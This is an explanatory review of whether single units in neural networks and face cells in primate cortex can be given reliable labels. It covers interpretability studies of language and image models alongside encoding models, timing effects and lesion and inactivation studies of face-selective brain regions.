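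The foxes and flames are good evidence for "V shape", because the older label gave no reason to expect them. Similarly, a clock and an apple excited face cells in monkeys, which led Tsao and colleagues to suspect that the cells analysed shape. But almost any two objects share some geometric property, so a researcher who looks for one after seeing the responses will often find it. A more convincing test would be to fix the new label first, then measure how well it predicts 4e:55's activity for thousands of new images, including cats photographed from angles that hide the V.

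According to Leiphone, Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear by cutting a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retraining it from scratch. If a shortage of units makes networks combine unrelated concepts, these 10 should have been hard to name. Instead, they responded to broader versions of the same concepts. For example, one unit detected both curves and rings, where the original network had ten curve detectors for different angles. This counts against the idea that any shortage produces arbitrary mixtures. But the test is fairly mild, because superposition is useful for concepts that rarely occur together, and nearly every photograph contains curves.

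In a different experiment, Cammarata studied the last layer of InceptionV1, where early researchers had found almost no units they could name. Cammarata trained versions with modern changes to the architecture but the same size and training data, and rates 99 to 100% of the units in that layer as easily interpretable. This shows that an image network can perform well without units that researchers can't name. The result alone does not show what the hard-to-interpret units in the original were doing. For that, Cammarata relies on retraining the old architecture and watching its least interpretable units grow.

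They grew by a process that Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. A unit starts by detecting one pattern, then adds related patterns, then patterns related to those. One unit in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might call it an arbitrary mixture. Its history explains the mixture but doesn't provide a short name for it, so predicting the unit's activity still requires a list of the patterns it responds to.

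### How many units have one job

Earlier attempts to name units in language models had gone badly. By Cammarata's account, the median unit in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and the 2023 OpenAI project could explain only about 1.7% of units by its most generous measure. The new essay reports much better results for Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. In many recent models a unit's activity can be negative as well as positive, and Cammarata counts the two signs separately, as the unit's "poles". In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

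The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a unit that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to stories of other voyages and steam engines. It is a *Titanic* unit if only strong activations count, but including weaker ones might make it a unit for sea travel or for the technology of that era. An automated tool also credited the unit with unrelated jobs because it looked only at the preceding words, while the unit was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as more than a rough guide.

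*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, replaces this judgement with three sets of measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small groups of units, called experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them.

They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations at every token. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%, so the weak activations have some effect, but much less than the strong ones. This supports ignoring weak activations when naming a unit, which removes much of the ambiguity in the *Titanic* case.

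Next, Tigges and colleagues grouped each unit's activations into "modes", according to the units that drove them and the later units they affected. Two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way. Most units had a single mode or one far more influential than the rest, though a unit for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some units are still polysemantic.

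Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of units, and other models used these descriptions in three tests. The models could tell passages that excited a unit from random text with 95% accuracy. They could also simulate the unit's activity well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off, and write text that excited it more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The simulation is the most demanding test, because the substitute activity has to work inside the model. Random text is an easy comparison, because most of it is unrelated to the description. Even 95% accuracy can leave many false alarms. If a unit fires in one passage out of 100, and a model using the description misjudges 5% of the passages that excite the unit and 5% of those that don't, only about 16% of the passages the model picks out will excite the unit.

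Independent support comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, who work at the research organisation Transluce and at Stanford University. They asked how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb form, kept the top ones and fixed all the others at their average activity. They then calculated

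faithfulness = (P_circuit − P_none) / (P_model − P_none)

where P is the preference for the correct form with only the chosen units working normally, with none of them, or with the whole model intact. A score of 1 means that the chosen units account for the entire preference. They also ran the reverse test, fixing the chosen units and leaving the rest alone, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete. About 200 units came close to perfect on both.

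Arora and colleagues found that a circuit made of units can be as small as one made of features from sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because researchers measured a layer's combined output, which mixes the units' contributions. Measuring the units themselves made the circuit about a hundred times smaller, and a better ranking method removed the remaining difference in size. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and found small sets of units for each step. So researchers can explain some behaviour using units, without first training another network. But a circuit can be small even if its units have other functions elsewhere, and tests on sentences built from templates reveal little about those functions.

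The most detailed reply so far tests only the claim that few units matter at a time. In the pseudonymous post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many units each of 23 open models needed to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense models, which use all their units for every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their units but more units in total.

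| Dense family | Smallest and largest model, in weights | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. They also left one always-active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active units, and a fairer ranking of all the active units together needed 12%. Token routing may also help make units look selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with a simple clustering program made units look almost as selective as the model's own router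 did. inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used.

These numbers are compatible with the 200 units that Arora and colleagues found, because choosing between "is" and "are" is one small part of predicting a word, while the loss depends on everything the model uses to predict the next token. They are also compatible with the estimate of 90%, which concerns how easy each unit is to name, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of that. But they limit how useful good names would be, because a person who understood every unit in the largest Gemma 3 model would still have 286,000 of them to consider for a single token.

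Outside critics have mostly attacked the essay's broader optimism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays objections reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

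Goodfire also has a financial interest in people believing that networks are readable, because it sells interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. This financial interest is a good reason to give more weight to results from other organisations, which largely agree with Goodfire's on the narrower question of whether units are usable at all.

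### What excites a unit and what it contributes

All the naming methods that start from top images or passages describe a unit's input. In most language models, a unit's effect on the rest of the network has a simpler form. The unit adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to a running total that later layers read:

contribution = a × w

Here a is the unit's activity, which changes from word to word, and w is the vector, which stays fixed after training. The unit pushes in the direction of w, or in the opposite direction when a is negative, no matter what excites it.

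*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to text about a password-cracking program and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by what excites it, the unit looks as polysemantic as 4e:55. But the program is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the unit makes the word "John" more likely. The automated description from the work of Choi and colleagues doesn't mention John because it describes what excites the unit, not the unit's effect on the output. The unit does respond to both topics, but only its effect on the word "John" explains why they belong together.

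Shone and Dunlap translated the contributions of many units into words and looked for cases in which a unit added two unrelated concepts at once. They found them in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure and Cammarata's 90% count different things, so one is not an error rate for the other. The John unit, for example, has one contribution but at least two kinds of trigger, and a unit with a narrow trigger might contribute something its trigger would not suggest.

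Shone and Dunlap moved units' outputs from one layer to another and found that a unit's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, but those units generally represented concepts related to the fact. So knowledge can be spread across many units and still consist of parts that people can name. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they selected units by both trigger and contribution, and used them to spot harmful text. The units' names were accurate enough to be useful, since the units did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but they usually did worse than programs trained on labelled examples.

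Faces may excite a "face unit" in an image network, but the unit may contribute mainly to the answer "wig" or "sunglasses", because those objects usually appear with faces. Knowing what excites a unit therefore isn't enough to predict what the network will lose if someone switches it off.

### When the images or texts change

A unit's name also depends on which collection a researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) recorded single units in BERT, an early language model from Google, as it processed sentences from four sources, including Wikipedia and a collection of books. The sentences from one source that most excited a given unit often had an obvious theme, but those from another source often had a different one. If two researchers had each searched a different source, they would have confidently given the unit different names.

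Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the narrowness of the collections. Each covers a small part of all possible English sentences, so the sentences in it that most strongly activate a unit may share a subject because of where they came from. The same could easily happen with images. The cat-and-car unit would look like a cat detector if tested only on pet photographs, or a car detector if tested only on a car dealer's catalogue. Adding more images of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

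Larger and more varied collections reduce the problem, and the custom-written text that Tigges and colleagues used goes somewhat further than any fixed collection. But testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire's results depend on. The post proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on invented sequences whose rule the model has to work out as it reads. Researchers hope to use interpretability to predict how models will behave in unfamiliar situations, where a name that holds only for ordinary text would be unreliable.

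## Models that predict face-cell responses: a code for faces or for general shapes

### Predicting a response from features

When a clock and an apple excited face cells in monkeys, Tsao and colleagues suspected that the cells were analysing shape. To test that idea on thousands of pictures, researchers need a numerical description of each one, which a trained image network can provide. An encoding model uses this description to predict how strongly a cell or region will respond to the picture.

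To build one, researchers show a large set of images to an animal and run the same images through a network, often AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A late layer of AlexNet gives 4,096 numbers per image. A standard statistical technique condenses these into perhaps 60 features that capture most of the differences between the images. The researchers then find the weights on those features that best reproduce the cell's firing rates, and test the weights on images they had set aside. The model is

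r = c·f

where r is the predicted response, f is the list of an image's features and c is the list of weights. The dot is an instruction to multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, add a constant, c₀, which is the response to an image whose features are all zero. If the features are coordinates, each image is a point in a space, and the weights form an arrow in that space. This arrow is the cell's preferred axis. It points from images that excite the cell weakly towards images that excite it strongly.

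Here is an invented cell that responds to only two features. The first is positive for stubby things and negative for spiky ones, and the second is positive for animate things and negative for inanimate ones. The cell's preferred axis is (4, 3) and its constant is 12.

| Image | Stubby or spiky | Animate or inanimate | Predicted spikes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 2 | 2 | 12 + 8 + 6 = 26 |
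| Clock | 2 | −1 | 12 + 8 − 3 = 17 |
| Spider | −2 | 1 | 12 − 8 + 3 = 7 |
| Chair | −2 | −1 | 12 − 8 − 3 = 1 |

The cell responds more strongly to the face, although neither feature is specific to faces. Any other image that scores 2 and 2 should excite it just as much, even if it looks nothing like a face. A researcher could also discover this without showing the cell a face. The clock, the spider and the chair give three equations, which are enough to solve for the numbers 4, 3 and 12 and predict a response of 26 to the face.

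On the domain-general view, every cell in the inferotemporal cortex responds to an image according to the image's position along one fixed axis in a shared space of object features, and a face cell is a cell whose axis points towards the faces. On the domain-specific view, a face cell processes faces in a way it processes nothing else, so its responses to clocks and chairs will not predict how it responds to different faces.

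### A map of objects

Bao, She and colleagues (2020), in *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, found signs of a shared space extending well beyond the face patches. According to Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson*, the work began when the researchers electrically stimulated a spot in the monkey cortex that belonged to no known patch. This activated three regions, where cells responded strongly to spiders, helicopters and chairs but hardly at all to faces. The objects that triggered strong responses had little in common except thin protrusions. When the researchers ran the pictures through AlexNet, one of its two most important features also separated spiky objects from faces.

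Together, the two features divide objects into four groups. Face patches, body patches and the newly found regions matched three of the groups, but no known region matched stubby objects such as radios and cups. The researchers searched for one and found a set of regions that responded to those objects. This is strong evidence for the map, because the search could easily have failed.

Bao and colleagues also tested the features separately from the categories. They made "fake objects" with features from each quarter of the map, and scans with these images showed the same arrangement of regions, although the fake objects in the face quarter did not look like real faces. For the body patch, they compared pictures of bodies with other pictures that had equally body-like features. The features described the patch's responses better than the label "body" did. In a sample of 29 cells, the encoding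 model explained an average of 49.1% of the variation in responses, close to the 55.9% that could be explained given the noise.

The two features are harder to name. With a different set of pictures, the second one separated curved shapes from straight-edged ones and no longer clearly separated animate from inanimate things. Naming an axis from a limited collection of images therefore has the same problem as naming a unit that way.

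In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) tested what face cells encode, using responses in and around macaque face patches to hundreds of objects. The responses to non-faces were graded and predicted how strongly the cells preferred faces, much as responses to the clock, spider and chair did for the invented cell. Features from networks trained on general objects could explain this link, but colour and simple shape properties could not, so roundness alone is unlikely to explain why a clock excites a face cell. Vinken and colleagues concluded that researchers should describe such cells by their direction in a general object space, and criticised studying only the most effective stimulus.

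### Learning about faces from scenes without people

Photographs of objects often include people, so the images used to train a network on general objects usually contain many faces. An encoding model built on such a network might rely on face units already in it. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, raised this objection to the work of Vinken and colleagues and avoided the problem by training networks from scratch on brain scans.

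They used fMRI data from four people who had each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes. They trained a network from random weights to predict the response of every FFA voxel to each photograph, without labels for what the photographs showed. On new photographs, it was about as accurate as a model based on AlexNet, although AlexNet had been trained on a million images and this network on only 35,000.

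Khosla and Wehbe then used network dissection to label the part of the network that represented each voxel. The best match was "head", because faces are labelled as parts of heads in their images. The median overlap score was 0.125, compared with 0.08 for the head detectors in AlexNet. So the FFA's responses alone were enough to produce face detectors in a network.

Next, they trained a new network on photographs that contained no people. The number of voxels whose models matched "head" fell only from 2,192 to 1,935, and "head" remained the best match by a wide margin. The median overlap fell more, from about 0.13 to 0.08. The network also predicted the FFA's responses slightly better for photographs of people than for other photographs. Results were similar when they also excluded photographs of animals from the training.

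Such a network can learn about faces only from the FFA's responses to other things. Khosla and Wehbe suggest that ordinary scenes contain many face-like arrangements, some too subtle for people to notice, and that these excite the FFA to some degree. When they searched for the images that would most excite two of this network's voxel models, they got concentric circles.

The experiment shows that one can infer the adult FFA's preference for faces from its responses to other things. It does not show that a face area could form without exposure to faces, because the four people had seen faces all their lives. Removing the photographs labelled "person" may also have left in some faces, such as those on dolls, statues and posters. Even so, the result would be hard to explain if the FFA only detected whether a face was present and its responses to objects were noise.

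Other results in the same paper support keeping "face" in the label. Khosla and Wehbe trained similar networks on three other regions, which respond most to bodies, written words and places, and tested how well each network's output distinguished 20 people. The FFA network scored 85%, slightly better than the others (79 to 80%) and a network trained on general objects (78%), but below a network trained specifically on faces (96%). Even if the cortex applies general filters to everything, those filters favour only a handful of categories. When Khosla and Wehbe trained a network on 28,910 voxels across the whole ventral visual cortex, which processes what things are, it developed detectors for heads, signs, skin and food, and a few for parts of scenes, but none for cars, doors or chairs.

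### The search for a non-face that the FFA prefers

Advocates of the domain-specific view can accept that the FFA responds to objects in an orderly way. It would be a more serious problem for them if some untested object excited the FFA more than any face does, a possibility Kanwisher had raised. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021), Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues, including Kanwisher, used an encoding model to search for such an object.

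They scanned four people, showing them each of 185 images at least 20 times. They then modelled the average response of the FFA as a weighted sum of features from ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier than AlexNet. They did the same for one region that responds most strongly to places and another that responds most strongly to bodies. They compared the models' predictions with those of professors who study these regions, and with volunteers' ratings of how typical each image was of the region's supposed category.

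| Correlation with the measured responses, averaged over regions | All images | Images within one category |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding models | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Professors | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Volunteers | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The word "face" therefore describes much of what the FFA does but leaves out real differences between its responses to individual images. Even experts could not predict most of these differences.

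Ratan Murty and colleagues used the model to screen about 3.5 million images. The 5,000 with the highest predicted responses were all faces. One of the three image collections consisted entirely of faces, so they removed it and searched again. The top 5,000 images still all contained faces. They also had a program synthesise pictures to maximise the predicted response, and it produced recognisable faces.

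Researchers find the FFA by its preference for faces, which could have guaranteed this outcome. To check, Ratan Murty and colleagues selected units in AlexNet that preferred faces on the same kind of localiser and built an encoding model of them in the same way. They found that 85% of this model's top images were not faces, so a part can pass the localiser and still prefer something else. Faces made up a much larger share of the FFA model's top images. But the researchers never scanned people looking at those images, so the FFA result depends on the model's predictions. They expected the model to do poorly on line drawings and on faces that viewers infer from context, and it could also be wrong about other unusual images.

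The search supports the claim that faces excite the FFA most but does not settle whether the code is specific to faces. The successful model was a weighted sum of general features, and networks trained only on faces made worse predictions. *Face and Body Perception*, a collection of conference abstracts, includes a report that removing a network's category-selective units did not significantly reduce how well it predicted responses in category-selective brain regions. The invented cell shows how both findings can be true, since it responds most to a face even though neither of the features it responds to is specific to faces.

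General features need not be shapes, either. Van Dyck and Dobs (2026), in *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, analysed scans of three people who had viewed images from hundreds of categories. A few dimensions, mostly related to meaning, explained which categories produced selective responses in the cortex. Explaining selectivity in artificial networks took more dimensions, most of them visual. The rankings of categories in brains and networks agreed only moderately. Three people is a small sample, but the difference is a reason not to assume that the brain uses the same features as an image network, even when the network's features predict the brain's responses well.

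### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

If a face cell has one fixed axis, researchers should find the same axis whether they fit the model to its responses to faces or to objects. Shi and colleagues fitted the model both ways for cells they recorded in three macaques. The cells were in a patch called ML, in the middle of the temporal lobe, and in another called AM, further forward. They showed each image for 150 milliseconds.

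When they averaged over most of the response, each cell's face and object axes were unrelated. The object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, which agrees with Vinken and colleagues, but the face axes of the same cells pointed in many different directions. Weights fitted to faces explained none of the variation in responses to objects, and vice versa.

A model can fail in this way simply because faces occupy a small part of object space, where weights fitted to images from other parts may be inaccurate. To check for this, Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis on 126 face-preferring units in AlexNet, each of which has a single axis by design. The face and object axes agreed for those units, so if the cells used the same axis for faces and other objects, the method should have revealed it.

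Then they fitted the axes again for each 20-millisecond slice of the response. From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the face and object axes pointed in similar directions, towards faces. After that, the face axes changed direction, while the object axes did not. In ML, 62% of the cells clearly reversed their tuning to faces on the two main features, as did 57% in AM, where the change came later.

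For example, during the first 100 milliseconds, the invented cell's response to any image is 12 + 4f₁ + 3f₂ spikes a second, where f₁ and f₂ are the two features. A typical face that scores 2 on both features produces 26 spikes a second, and a less typical face that scores 1 on both produces 19. After the switch, the cell's response to faces becomes 34 − 4f₁ − 3f₂, so the typical face produces 20 and the less typical one 27. The response to the clock stays at 17 because objects do not trigger the switch.

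Besides the reversal, cells became sensitive to features that had not affected them before. One cell began to distinguish faces with close-set eyes and sharp chins from faces with wide-set eyes and round chins. The population's responses to faces also became more varied, and capturing 90% of the variation required 91 dimensions instead of 79.

To find out whether this helps to tell faces apart, Shi and colleagues used the cells' activity to reconstruct the faces the monkeys had seen. Early responses gave the best reconstructions with a few cells, while late responses did better with many. This is because a few cells are best used to capture the coarsest differences between faces. A decoder trained on early responses failed completely on late ones, and vice versa.

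Strong firing did not cause the switch. The 100 most effective non-faces excited the cells 1.29 times as strongly as the 100 least effective faces, but only the faces triggered the switch. Some degraded pictures of faces also triggered it, even though the cells responded weakly to them. A selectivity score based on average firing would not show this difference between faces and objects.

The main figures come from a single session with one monkey, but Shi and colleagues also recorded each patch in a second animal, and the results agreed. Their analysis covers only 151 of the 563 cells in the main recording from ML, so the 62% applies only to those 151.

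The discovery supports the domain-specific view. However, many cells outside the face patches also changed their axes when the monkey saw the kind of object those cells responded to most strongly, though the change was usually weaker and less consistent. The operation may therefore be common in the inferotemporal cortex, with faces triggering it in the face patches.

### Why a fixed network does not switch

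AlexNet passes activity through its layers only once per image, so a unit cannot first respond more to typical faces and then more to unusual ones. To change its tuning partway through a response, a cell needs further input after its first spikes, for instance from neighbours that the same image has excited. Networks whose connections carry activity back to the same layer or to earlier ones are called recurrent.

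ML switched before AM did, so the cause is unlikely to be a signal sent back from AM. Shi and colleagues suspect that active cells inhibit their neighbours within each patch. They trained a small recurrent network to reverse a pattern of activity from one time step to the next, and found that a simple form of this inhibition was enough. Because they trained the network to produce the reversal, the result shows only that such a circuit could work. Doris Tsao, who led the research, acknowledged in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) that the team lacks conclusive evidence about the cause.

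The earlier evidence for a general code is consistent with the switch. Vinken and colleagues predicted how strongly cells prefer faces to objects, and the object axes point towards faces. The encoding models of the FFA relied on measurements of blood flow, which changes over seconds, too slowly to reveal a switch that takes less than 20 milliseconds. Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist at the Université de Montréal who did not take part in the research, told The Transmitter that the two theories had described the same thing at different times.

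### Labels that ignore time

Averaged over both periods, the invented cell fires 23 spikes a second for both the typical face and the less typical one. The average therefore doesn't show that the cell distinguishes these faces both before and after the switch. The average is still higher for faces than for the clock, so "prefers faces" remains true. But a label that says what the cell does with faces has to include a time. The cell helps to detect faces for the first 100 milliseconds or so, and then helps to tell them apart.

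Shi and colleagues note that She and colleagues had already found a late change of axis that depended on whether the face was familiar to the monkey. A complete description of such a cell might therefore have to include the image, the time since it appeared and the monkey's familiarity with the face.

Yuelin Shi is more positive about labels. In Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*, Shi argues that the switch shows when the brain itself treats something as a face, so the category is "not a label imposed by the experimenter". To apply this idea to a single picture, Shi and colleagues compared the pattern of firing across cells at 60 to 80 milliseconds with the pattern at 100 to 120. If the cells that fired most at first were among those that fired least later, the picture counted as more face-like. Human and monkey faces produced a clear reversal. Dog faces gave mixed results, and objects that look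 like faces had weaker effects.

This test is useful for borderline cases because nobody has to decide beforehand whether a picture shows a face. But it still depends partly on the researchers' categories, because they located the patches by comparing faces with other things and calibrated the score on pictures that people had already sorted into faces and objects.

The switch's function for the animal is also uncertain. Johannes Fahrenfort, a cognitive psychologist in Amsterdam, suggested to The Transmitter that it might reflect a change in how the brain organises the image, or in conscious experience, rather than a move from detecting faces to telling them apart. Shi replied that these could describe the same event at different levels. The monkeys earned juice for keeping their eyes on a small spot and never had to recognise anyone, so the recordings cannot show whether the switch helps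 them identify faces.

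## Damage studies: what is lost when the face part is removed

Recordings and encoding models describe what a part responds to. Researchers test whether face recognition depends on the part by looking at what a person, an animal or a network can no longer do once that part is damaged or removed.

A woman who can no longer recognise faces after a stroke but still recognises chairs has what neurologists call a single dissociation. The stroke may have destroyed a part of the brain specialised for faces, but the same pattern could occur because faces are harder to recognise than chairs. If one general visual system needs 80% of its capacity for faces and 50% for chairs, damage that leaves 60% will abolish face recognition and spare chair recognition, even though no part of the system specialises in faces.

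A patient who recognises chairs but not faces after brain damage might struggle only because faces are harder to recognise. A second patient who recognises faces but not chairs would rule out this explanation, since faces cannot be both harder and easier than chairs. Together, the two patients form a double dissociation, which shows that the two abilities depend on at least partly different mechanisms, but not what those mechanisms do.

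### People who lost faces and a man who lost everything else

The German neurologist Joachim Bodamer coined the term prosopagnosia in 1947 to describe the condition of patients with brain injuries who could no longer recognise people by their faces. Acquired prosopagnosia usually follows damage to the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes, on the right side or on both. Most patients can still detect faces, and they recognise friends by voice, clothing or gait.

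Stroke damage follows blood vessels rather than the borders of functional areas, so it is usually much larger than the FFA, and many patients also lose colour vision or part of the visual field. Jason Barton and colleagues narrowed the location somewhat in 2002, when they reported that damage including the FFA impaired people's perception of how the features of a face are arranged. But an intact FFA is not enough for normal face recognition. A woman known as PS became severely face-blind after a head injury that spared her right FFA, which still responds more to faces than to objects. Her damage includes the right occipital face area, a face-selective region further back in the brain.

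The best-known patient with the reverse pattern is CK, who suffered a head injury in a road accident. He could no longer read normally or recognise most everyday objects by sight. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch, Gordon Winocur and Marlene Behrmann published nineteen experiments with him, in which he recognised upright faces as well as other people did, including faces in caricatures and cartoons. When they showed him Giuseppe Arcimboldo's paintings of faces made of fruit and vegetables, he saw the faces but could not identify what they were made of. He did much worse than other people with upside-down faces, which suggests that people normally recognise those with help from the system he had lost.

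CK's case is also relevant to the dispute about expertise. He had collected thousands of toy soldiers, and after the accident he could no longer tell them apart. A car enthusiast known as RM became unable to recognise faces, including his wife's, but still identified models of car better than healthy volunteers did. If one part of the brain served everything a person is expert in, CK should still have been able to tell his soldiers apart, and RM should have lost his ability to identify cars. These are only two cases, however, and nobody had tested either man before his injury. CK's scans also showed no clearly bounded damage, so his case shows that face recognition and object recognition can be separated, but not where in the brain either happens.

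### Disrupting three areas with magnetic pulses

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) lets researchers choose where to disrupt the brain. A coil held against the scalp produces rapid magnetic pulses, which induce currents in the cortex below and briefly disturb its normal activity. Although TMS stimulates the brain, researchers often use it to mimic temporary damage, and each volunteer can serve as their own healthy control.

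In 2009 David Pitcher and colleagues applied TMS to three neighbouring regions on the right side of the brain, which they had located in each volunteer with fMRI. One was the occipital face area, and the other two responded most to bodies and to objects. The volunteers had to tell apart similar faces, similar bodies or similar objects. Pulses over each region made them worse only with that region's category. This triple dissociation is hard to explain by differences in task difficulty or by the discomfort of the pulses, since the pulses impaired each task at only one of the three sites.

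According to *The Extrastriate Body Area and identity processing*, later work found that pulses over the body area also make it harder to detect people in natural scenes, but not cars. The label "body area" therefore predicted a loss in a task that nobody had used to choose the label. The equivalent experiment cannot be done on the FFA, which lies too deep for the pulses to reach.

### Switching off part of a face patch

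In monkeys, researchers can silence deeper tissue with drugs. Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017), in *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, trained two macaques to find a target (a human face, a monkey's body or a shoe) among 24 objects on a cluttered touchscreen. They varied how visible the objects were, and resized and rotated the faces so that the monkeys could not rely on a simple cue. Then they injected muscimol, which silences neurons for several hours, into ML, the middle face patch where Shi and colleagues later found cells that change their tuning. The injection also contained a substance visible in scans, which showed how far the drug had spread.

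Over 11 sessions, the monkeys' performance at finding faces fell by about 11%. The visibility at which they found half of the faces rose from 0.37 to 0.45, on a scale where higher numbers mean clearer pictures. With the drug, they found faces at a visibility of 0.85 only as often as they normally found faces at 0.49. Their performance with bodies and shoes did not fall significantly, and the loss for faces was significantly larger than the loss for either. Performance recovered after the drug wore off. Injections beside ML had only a weak effect, which could have been due to chance.

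The 11% loss shows that ML contributes to detecting faces, but not how much detection would survive without any face patches. The drug reached only 44% of ML on average, on one side of the brain, and the monkey temporal lobes contain 12 face patches. The monkeys could also move their eyes freely and so use the other hemisphere. The loss shrank by about one percentage point with each session, perhaps because they learned to do this.

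The choice of targets also leaves it somewhat uncertain whether the "face" label is right. If face cells encode general object features, as Vinken and colleagues argue, silencing ML might also make it harder to find objects that look somewhat like faces, such as clocks. Bodies and shoes are poor tests of this because neither looks much like a face. The experiment also does not test identification. Muscimol silences both the early and late responses in ML, so separating their roles would require silencing the cells only after the switch.

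Silencing the patch also changes where monkeys look. In *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces*, two monkeys looked at pictures of faces after an injection of muscimol into the middle face patch. On average, they looked 1.4 and 1.0 seconds longer at the eye on the injected side than at the other eye. An injection into a control area had a similar but weaker effect in one monkey and none in the other. The label "detects faces" may therefore leave out part of what the patch contributes to behaviour, such as guiding gaze once the animal has found a face.

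### Face blindness without an injury

People with developmental prosopagnosia have had severe trouble recognising faces all their lives, despite normal eyesight and intelligence and no known brain injury. If the FFA is necessary for recognising faces, one might expect them to lack it. In *Gyral Crowns Contribute to the Cortical Infrastructure of Human Face Processing* (January 2026), Willbrand, Kelly and colleagues reported scans of 22 people with the condition and 25 without it. The researchers divided the FFA into two regions, one near the middle of the fusiform gyrus and one further back.

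Willbrand and colleagues found at least one of the two face-selective regions in all but two of the face-blind volunteers' 44 hemispheres. The middle region averaged 133 square millimetres in these volunteers, compared with 209 in the comparison group. The region further back did not differ significantly in size. In both places, the ridge of cortex on which the region sits was lower in face-blind people.

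In the two groups combined, people with a larger middle region tended to do better on a standard test of memory for faces. The correlation was 0.33, so size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in people's rankings. The correlation for the region further back was 0.13, but the difference between the two correlations was uncertain. The link between the height of the ridge and the size of the region was better supported, because it also appeared in scans of 1,053 other people.

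Willbrand and colleagues do not claim that a low ridge causes face blindness. The shape of the cortex might limit how a face area develops, or a lifetime of using faces differently might alter the cortex. The groups overlapped too much to diagnose the condition from a scan. "Size" here means the amount of tissue whose preference for faces passes a threshold, so a region may measure smaller because it is less selective, even if it contains as much cortex. Like PS, these people have tissue that any localiser would label a face area, but they still cannot recognise faces well.

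### Removing filters from a network trained on faces and objects

Damage can be much more precise in an artificial network. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Katharina Dobs, Julio Martinez, Alexander Kell and Nancy Kanwisher trained a network of a design called VGG-16 to recognise both people and objects. The network had to choose every answer from a single list containing both. It learned to recognise them about as well as separate networks trained on faces or objects alone.

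Dobs and colleagues then tested whether the network relied on different filters for faces and objects. A filter is a set of weights that the network reuses at every position in the image, so removing one silences a whole grid of units. Within each layer, they removed one filter at a time and ranked the filters twice, by how much each removal increased the network's errors on faces and by how much it increased errors on objects. They then removed the top filters in the face ranking together, tested the network on new images, restored the filters and did the same with the object ranking.

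In the early layers, removing either the top face filters or the top object filters damaged both tasks, as expected of filters that detect edges and colours. In later layers, removing the top face filters greatly reduced the network's ability to identify people and did much less harm to its recognition of objects, while removing the top object filters did the reverse. This is a double dissociation within one network. Michalowski describes the same progression in the brain, from general visual machinery to parts dedicated to faces. Dobs and colleagues also found some separation, to varying degrees, for other categories of object.

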